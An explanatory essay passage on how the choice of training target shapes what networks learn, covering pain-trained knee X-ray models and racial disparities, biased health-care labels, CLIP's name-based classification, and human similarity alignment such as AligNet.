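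More careful grading corrects only the first fault, and a rough calculation shows it would have helped little here. If the readers' mistakes are random and equally common, the correlation between two readers equals the share of the variation in grades that is not noise. That correlation was 0.83 in the 1957 study. Random noise reduces c by about this factor but does not change the groups' average grades. Perfect grading would therefore raise the part of the racial difference that the grade accounts for from 0.9 points to 0.9 / 0.83, or about 1.1 points, which is 10 per cent of the difference instead of 9. Having a senior radiologist settle every disputed grade would do no better, because the senior radiologist would be looking for the same signs.

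The same fault occurs with labels that contain no errors. Mullainathan (2021), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, describes a program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The cost records were correct, and the program predicted future health costs accurately for both Black and white patients. But Black patients receive less care at the same level of illness, so Black patients who scored high enough for automatic enrolment had 28 per cent more chronic illness than white patients who did. Ranking patients by illness would have raised the Black share of those enrolled from 18 to 47 per cent.

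Diagnoses can fail as labels in a similar way. According to *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), Black patients in the United States see primary care doctors less often than white patients with the same health. A model that predicts diabetes diagnoses well will therefore underestimate how many Black patients have diabetes. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and Coston (2023) treat disease status as not directly observed, and every recorded label as a stand-in for it.

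Pierson's co-author Mullainathan contrasts predicting a patient's pain with automating a doctor's judgement, which also automates the doctor's errors. For the knee, "errors" is slightly misleading, because the larger problem is what radiologists leave out when they grade correctly. Another co-author, Ziad Obermeyer, told Discover in *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* that many seemingly biological targets are "in fact just someone's opinion".

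The choice of target could affect who gets an operation. Pierson and colleagues simulated a rule that makes a knee eligible for replacement if it has both severe pain and severe damage. Among Black patients' knees, 11 per cent were eligible when they measured damage by the grade and 22 per cent when they used the network's score. Both measures classed the same total number of knees as severely damaged. The simulation does not show who would have had surgery, or whether it would have helped them.

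### Pain is an imperfect target too

People with the same knee damage can feel different amounts of pain. Mullainathan lists stress, access to painkillers, ways of coping and support from others as possible reasons. Reported pain is therefore also an indirect measure of knee damage.

How much this matters depends on whether the outside causes are related to what the X-ray shows. The network trained on squared error, which is lowest when the prediction equals the average pain of all patients whose X-rays look the same. If we write pain as a part K caused by the knee plus a part O caused by everything else, the best prediction for an X-ray x is

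E[pain | x] = E[K | x] + E[O | x]

If stress is equally common whatever the knee looks like, the last term is the same for every X-ray and does not affect the ranking of knees. But a physically demanding job might both leave visible wear on the joint and cause stress that makes pain worse. The network would then attribute some of the pain caused by stress to the knee. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that better labels cannot completely solve such problems when the real target is how ill a patient would be without the confounding causes, because nobody can record that.

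Grote and Keeling (2022), in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, object that Pierson and colleagues assume the pain differences arise inside the knee without giving a causal explanation. Pierson and colleagues did have some evidence for this, because their network was given only X-rays and accounted for part of the difference even without Black patients in its training set. But Grote and Keeling are right that the mechanism is missing. A trial could test whether the pain arises inside the knee by offering treatment for the joint to patients with a low grade and a bad network score, and measuring whether their pain improved more than that of similar untreated patients.

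Doctors would also find the network's score hard to check. A radiologist who doubts a grade of 3 can look for the spurs and the narrowed gap. Pierson and colleagues' map showed that the area around the joint affected the pain network's score most, but they could not say what the network was using there. The features that radiologists had recorded accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in its predictions. Some of the rest may be ordinary early signs that nobody had recorded, because the study recorded most of these features only for patients who reached at least grade 2 in one knee, and the team filled in zeros for the others.

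*Knee-xRAI* (2026) makes a network's grade easier to check by measuring the narrowing, the spurs and the hardened bone separately, which is possible because the grading scheme names these signs. A doctor who used both kinds of network might still have to choose between a reassuring grade and a worrying pain score when she can verify only the grade. Grote and Keeling raise a related concern, that clinicians would have to work with competing standards if different groups of patients had different algorithms.

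### Later evidence

According to HealthExec's *Want less bias in medical AI?*, Obermeyer and the cardiologist Eric Topol have proposed training more medical systems on what patients report, but only if the knee result can be replicated. In *An Algorithmic Approach to Understanding Osteoarthritic Knee Pain*, Hill, Byrum and colleagues (2023) repeated part of the experiment with about 53,000 single-knee X-rays from the same study, the Osteoarthritis Initiative. They cropped each image closely around the joint to remove clinic-specific marks. Their network accounted for 14 per cent of the variation in pain, close to Pierson's 16 per cent. They did not compare racial groups.

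They also looked at knees whose pain did not fit their grade. A version of the network that gave yes-or-no answers correctly classified 404 of the 710 painful knees with grade 0, but only 13 of the 88 grade 4 knees with little pain. The first result is less impressive because the network flagged so many knees that it would have caught many painful ones anyway. At a slightly different pain threshold, it wrongly flagged 39 per cent of all the knees that did not meet the threshold.

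Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, used different data, from a large American health system. They sorted 20,030 patients into three groups by age, grade, pain and other illnesses, without using race. One group averaged 8.1 out of 10 for pain and 2.5 for grade. Another had worse X-rays, with an average grade of 2.9, but averaged 4.0 for pain. Black patients made up 54 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second.

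This confirms in new patients that the grade and reported pain diverge more often for Black patients. It does not show that the extra pain comes from the knee, because Alkhatatbeh and colleagues did not train a network to predict pain from the images. The group in severe pain also had the highest obesity rate, 40 per cent, so at least some of the difference could have other causes.

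## Targets that say more than a class number: names, feature lists and similarity judgements

As targets, pain and the Kellgren-Lawrence grade each give a network only one number per knee. Other targets contain more of what people know about a category, such as its name, a list of its properties, or judgements of how closely it resembles other things.

### Matching pictures with text

An ordinary classifier learns the same thing whatever its classes are called. Names make a big difference to what CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021, learns. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million pairs of internet pictures and their accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each.

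CLIP has two networks, called encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers and the other turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training takes 32,768 pairs at a time and computes the cosine s_ij between every picture i and every text j. After multiplying the cosines by a scale factor a, it applies a softmax:

p_ij = exp(a s_ij) / Σ_k exp(a s_ik)

The right answer for picture i is its own text, so the loss is −ln p_ii. A second term does the same in the other direction, from texts to pictures. Each batch is in effect a classification problem with 32,768 classes, where each class has one picture and its name is a sentence. A training step moves a picture towards its own text and away from the others, much as the label moved the beagle towards the dog weights. But an ordinary classifier has a separate set of weights for "dog", whereas CLIP computes them from the word,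 using a text encoder also trained on millions of other captions.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and choosing the closest. Its best version reached 76.2 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures.

Radford and colleagues also estimated how many labelled pictures it takes to match a class's written name. They kept CLIP's picture representations and trained an ordinary linear classifier on a few labelled pictures per class. On ImageNet, the classifier needed about 16 pictures per class to do as well as the written names. Across all their datasets, the median was 5.4 and the range was from less than one to 184. Their explanation is similar to Yudkowsky's argument about smiles. A single photograph of a beagle on a sofa could be an example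 of a dog, a sofa or an indoor scene, and the name specifies which one is meant.

When trained on all the labelled pictures, however, the linear classifier scored 10 to 25 points higher than classification by name on most datasets. Part of that lead comes from real visual knowledge that the names did not supply, and part may come from knowledge of how a particular dataset uses its classes, which no name can convey.

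### One word for a bird and a machine

ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the wading bird and one for the construction machine. If both become "A photo of a crane", the text encoder produces the same numbers for each. The two classes then get the same score on every picture, however well the image encoder separates birds from machines.

Suppose a photograph of a construction crane has a cosine of 0.24 with "A photo of a crane", the sentence used for both the machine and the bird, and 0.22 with "A photo of a forklift". With a scale factor of 100, the largest that CLIP allows, the outputs are 24 for each crane class and 22 for the forklift. If these were the only classes, the probabilities would be 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Now suppose someone writes a separate description for each crane, without changing the picture or the weights, and the cosines become 0.27 for the machine and 0.18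 for the bird. The outputs are then 27, 18 and 22, and the probability of the machine rises above 0.99.

Ogezi, Hauer and Kondrak measured the effect on real pictures in *Semantically-Prompted Language Models Improve Visual Descriptions* (2023). With the ambiguous sentence, CLIP got 46 per cent of the birds right and none of the machines. We would expect this if the software breaks ties in favour of the earlier class, since the bird comes first in ImageNet's list. They then had a language model write fuller descriptions based on the WordNet entry for each sense. Accuracy rose to 78 per cent for the birds and 76 per cent for the machines.

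An exact definition can work less well than a plain name. Across all 1,000 classes, CLIP scored 71.0 per cent with the plain name in a sentence, 72.3 per cent with one generated description per class, and 44.7 per cent with WordNet's definitions. WordNet correctly defines a corkscrew as a bottle opener that pulls corks, but this definition includes little about its appearance, whereas the generated description includes a spiral blade. Some generated descriptions are wrong, such as the one for the European goldfinch, which has a yellow face instead of the crimson one correctly listed in WordNet.

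Even small changes in wording help. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy on ImageNet by putting each class name into "A photo of a ..." instead of using the name alone, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 such sentences.

In *Flaws of ImageNet*, Kisel and colleagues used OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, to list the classes that gained most from new names. The first three rows of the table compare ImageNet's names with OpenAI's replacements, and the others compare OpenAI's names with those from Kisel and colleagues.

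| Old name | Accuracy | New name | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| sorrel | 0% | common sorrel horse | 98% |
| bluetick | 0% | Bluetick Coonhound | 78% |
| notebook, notebook computer | 16% | notebook computer | 66% |
| canoe | 48% | kayak | 100% |
| coffeemaker | 48% | coffeepot | 84% |
| espresso machine | 50% | espresso machine | 72% |

"Sorrel" can mean a colour of horse, but it more often means a plant, so the old name was a poor match for pictures that the encoder could evidently already recognise as horses. The last row shows that a class can gain when only its neighbour's name changes, because fewer pictures of espresso machines are matched to "coffeepot" than to "coffeemaker". The gain for "notebook" may partly come at the expense of ImageNet's laptop class, which contains the same kind of computer.

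The kayak case is different because the new name corrects the mistake in the validation set's "canoe" class but would be wrong for most of the training pictures. Kisel and colleagues found their names by trial and error, and choosing names by their score on labelled pictures brings information from the labels into the wording.

### Where a name gets its content

CLIP's text encoder learns what "crane" means from captions that contain the word and the pictures beside them. If someone renamed the class "dog" to "Tuesday", CLIP would match the class to the kinds of pictures that people caption with "Tuesday". A class name therefore carries the meaning that caption writers give it, which may differ from what the dataset's builders meant. When Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP on the training pictures in ImageNet's muddled class "tiger cat", it classified 57 per cent as tabbies, 24 per cent as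 tigers and only 7 per cent as tiger cats.

Names can also improve training if they fit the pictures. *Renovating Names in Open-Vocabulary Segmentation Benchmarks* (2024) concerns models that outline and name the regions of a picture. Giving each region its own name during training, instead of one set of names for the whole class, improved results on the training dataset and on others. Synonyms that GPT-4 produced from the class names alone did worse than the original names, which makes sense because they add no information about what is in each picture.

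The text encoder also limits how much of a description the model can use. CLIP's encoder can process only 77 tokens, or word fragments, at a time. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) describes an industrial successor to CLIP that uses a language model instead, because its designers found the usual encoder too small to handle some descriptions.

Models trained on class numbers still score highest against ImageNet's original labels. In a study of multimodal models, Kisel and colleagues compared models on 625 classes using those labels. The label-trained EVA-02 scored 90.1 per cent, compared with 84.1 for SigLIP 2 (a successor to CLIP), 76.4 for GPT-4o and 68.7 for the open model Qwen3-VL. Corrected labels almost halve the gap between the best multimodal model and the best label-trained one. GPT-4o is no longer a recent model, but GPT-5.4 also trailed EVA-02 on ReImageNet.

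The scores depend on how the model is asked to answer. LLaVA-OneVision, another open model, scored 43.4 per cent when it had to pick from a list of all 1,000 names, and 62.0 per cent when it described the picture freely and software found the nearest class name. GPT-4o scored higher with the list, at 75.4 per cent against 70.9.

Kisel and colleagues came close to comparing names with labels directly. They took DINOv3, which learns its representations from pictures without class labels, and turned it into a classifier in two ways. One version matched pictures with written names, which do not inherit the dataset's labelling mistakes. The other gave each picture the class of the most similar labelled training pictures. Where the original label was right and the picture showed one class, the version with labelled examples was slightly ahead, at 92.5 per cent to 90.3. Where the original label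 was wrong, the version with names led by 36.0 to 27.1, even though it used a much smaller network.

### Lists of properties

A name works only if the encoder has already learned the word. A list of properties can instead describe a class by what it shares with other classes. Suppose the list has five entries: fur, four legs, barking, living as a pet, and an engine. A dog is then (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), a fox (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and a lorry (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The dog is √2 from the fox and √5 from the lorry, whereas one-hot vectors put all three the same distance apart. Training raises the outputs for fur and four legs on pictures of both dogs and foxes, which encourages the network to represent the two animals similarly.

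Hanjie, Deshpande and Narasimhan (2022), in *Semantic Supervision*, use this idea to classify images from classes that were not in the training data. They replace each class's output weights with an encoding of a description, either a sentence or a structured list of attributes, so adding a class requires only a new description. One of their datasets has photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 attributes such as fur and swimming. They trained on 27 of these kinds, and their method did 15 percentage points better than earlier methods on kinds left out of training.

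In *Can deep convolutional networks explain the semantic structure that humans see*, Suresh, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked whether such lists also bring a network's representations closer to people's. They trained two AlexNets on the same 330,000 photographs in 86 categories. One learned to output the category, and the other learned to output all of the category's semantic features, taken from property lists that a group in Leuven had collected. People then compared the categories three at a time.

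The two networks arranged the pictures very differently, from the early layers to the last. The one trained on features matched people's similarity judgements more closely and predicted their choices better. The published abstract doesn't give the size of the difference, so this is evidence that the feature-trained network did better, but not that it did much better.

Each list describes a whole category, so every photograph of a dog has the same target, just as it would with a class number. Both networks received the same grouping of the pictures into 86 categories, but the second also received information about how the categories relate to one another. It could not have learned from its targets that one particular dog looks like a wolf.

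*Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* (2017), an earlier study, compared several ways of predicting how similar people find pictures of objects. Models based on categories did better than models based on features. The last layer of an AlexNet trained on class labels also beat all the feature models, but not the best category model. That category model used labels at several nested levels, so a dog could also count as an animal. Nested labels group dogs with foxes, which a single class number does not. Both studies probably support the idea that relations between classes matter, but differ on whether a list of features is the best way to record them.

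Unlike feature lists, captions also describe what the things in a picture are doing. In *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision*, Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to take a photograph and predict the 512 numbers that a language model had computed from people's captions for it. They trained a control network only to identify which categories of object were present. They then compared both networks with brain scans of eight people looking at thousands of other photographs. The caption network predicted brain activity better, even in early visual areas, where few would expect sentences to matter. It also predicted brain activity better than the caption numbers themselves did, so part of the match came from how the network computed those numbers from pixels.

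### Odd one out

The most direct way to teach a network which things people find alike is to ask people and train it on their answers. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in 2025) started from THINGS, a dataset in which people had looked at three pictures at a time and chosen the odd one out. Someone who chooses the lorry from a dog, a fox and a lorry is judging the dog and the fox to be the most similar pair.

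A model can do the same task by computing a similarity for each of the three pairs and applying a softmax. If the similarities are 2 for dog and fox, 0 for dog and lorry, and 0.5 for fox and lorry, the probabilities are 0.74, 0.10 and 0.16. The first is the probability that the lorry is the odd one out. Training can compare these probabilities with the distribution of people's choices, so a triplet on which people disagree gets a soft target.

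People can't judge every triplet, because the 1,854 objects in THINGS make about a billion and ImageNet's training pictures make more than 10^17. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore built a teacher from an existing image-text model, SigLIP. They learned a linear transformation of its representations to match its choices to people's on THINGS, with a penalty for distorting the original similarities too much. The teacher agreed with people on 61.7 per cent of test triplets. Guessing gives 33.3 per cent, and no model could exceed about 66.7 per cent because people disagree with one another.

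The team then used the teacher's representations to sort ImageNet's pictures into clusters, and drew triplets with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. The teacher gave a probability for each possible choice. Student networks with different kinds of earlier training learned to reproduce these probabilities, again with a penalty for moving far from their original weights. The students therefore learned from the human judgements indirectly, through a set of synthetic answers called AligNet.

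The team tested the students on new judgements from 473 people about three kinds of triplet. The last column of the table shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others.

| What the triplet tests | Before training on AligNet | After | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences, between unlike categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine differences, within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
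| The boundary of a class | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Networks trained on class labels were already about as good as people at the boundaries of classes. But on broad differences, ViT-B, an ordinary classifier, scored 36 per cent, barely better than guessing. One-hot targets give a network no reason to put lizards closer to dogs than to lemons. Before the extra training, ViT-B put lizards near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it put lizards near other animals.

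On broad differences, the students outscored a single person because the right answer was the majority's, and individuals often differ from the majority. Their higher score therefore doesn't show that they are more human than people are. Their uncertainty is better evidence that they became more like people. On broad differences, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, so the students tended to be less certain about the triplets on which people hesitated.

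Muttenthaler and colleagues also compared a student with a control without the human alignment. Where the two disagreed, every participant sided with the aligned student more often than with the control. So the human judgements contributed something that further training alone would not have.

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared nine AligNet models with the models they came from. Average accuracy on triplets rose from 48.0 to 57.9 per cent, and the aligned models also better predicted activity in a brain region that handles object recognition. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) tested six large vision models and found that their similarity judgements generally matched people's less closely for broad similarities than for fine ones. The weakness that AligNet addresses therefore persists in larger models.

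### Better on new pictures

Bringing a network's measure of similarity closer to people's judgements can also improve its classification. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four networks on ten datasets before and after this change, giving them one labelled picture per class. Accuracy improved in 32 of the 40 cases. On pictures of pets, one network's accuracy was 2.7 times as high as before.

They also used BREEDS, a set of tests in which the training and test pictures of a class show different kinds of thing. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. This comes close to testing whether the network has the annotators' concept, since nobody labelled the new kinds. Every network improved on every version of the test, and the ordinary classifier gained most. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong and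 people do not, gains reached 9.5 points.

Some of this may not come from human judgement. The students learned from SigLIP, which had been trained on a vast number of captioned pictures, and some of that knowledge may have been passed on with the similarities. Radford and colleagues' results have the same problem. CLIP lost much less accuracy on unusual pictures than ImageNet classifiers that were equally accurate on ordinary ones, but it had also trained on far more varied photographs, so the text may not explain the whole difference.

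Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested two multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the human triplets, both did about as well as the better vision models, or slightly better, but well below the AligNet students. Learning from language had not been enough to make these two agree with people as closely as the students did, though newer Gemini models might do better.

### Richer targets are still targets

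A sceptic can object that all these methods change what the network has to reproduce but not how it learns. CLIP's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the chance that a text belongs with a picture, so if people write "smile" under both yellow badges and faces, the best output for a badge is "smile". The AligNet students learn to match a teacher, which matches people imperfectly on 1,854 objects and has to extrapolate to everything else. A network could succeed at either task and still differ from people on pictures unlike those it trained on.

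CLIP did poorly on some tasks that captions seldom cover, including counting objects, reading German traffic signs and classifying satellite images. People with no special training do some of these easily.

But a written name, unlike a class number, lets a user adjust a category without labelling new pictures. Someone who wants to exclude badges can ask for "a photo of a person smiling" and add "a drawing of a smiley face" as a separate class. The encoder must have learned the difference from captions, and the user still has to think of badges, but this is much easier than collecting examples of every possible exception. It does not help in cases like Terri Schiavo's, where people have not agreed on the boundary that the words should describe.

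Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that human similarity judgements may vary between individuals and cultures, and that people are sometimes inconsistent or wrong. Similarity also depends on context, which the researchers' models ignore. For example, a zoologist may see a dog as similar to a wolf, while someone choosing a pet may see it as similar to a cat. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) reports that a model agrees better with people when it takes context into account.

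The sceptic's best evidence comes from networks that learned from class numbers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) studied ImageNet classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples. Earlier work had found such networks more human-like than ordinary ones, partly because pictures altered to change their answers also tend to change people's. The team searched for pictures on which two of these classifiers confidently disagreed, so that one might answer "lion" and the other "golden retriever". They used an image generator to keep the pictures recognisable. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judging each of the 1,008 pictures.

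Each picture was made so that two of the four classifiers gave opposite answers, and people had to pick one of those answers. Exactly one classifier matched the person's choice each time, so the average had to be 50 per cent. One classifier could still have matched people more often than the others, but none did to any useful extent. Their individual rates ranged from 48.6 to 51.3 per cent, while the majority of the other participants predicted the same choices 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

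Seventeen other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures give a fairer measure. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, which is well above chance but well below the 81.3 per cent agreement between one participant and another. The pictures were hard and came from only eight classes.

Reznik and colleagues showed that a network can look more human on one test and lose much of that resemblance on pictures chosen to expose the differences. They did not test AligNet students or models that classify by written names, so their result does not show that richer targets fail in the same way. The AligNet students have passed several tests on new pictures, but none that used pictures found by searching for disagreements between the students and people. The same search method would work on them, since it uses only a model's output probabilities.
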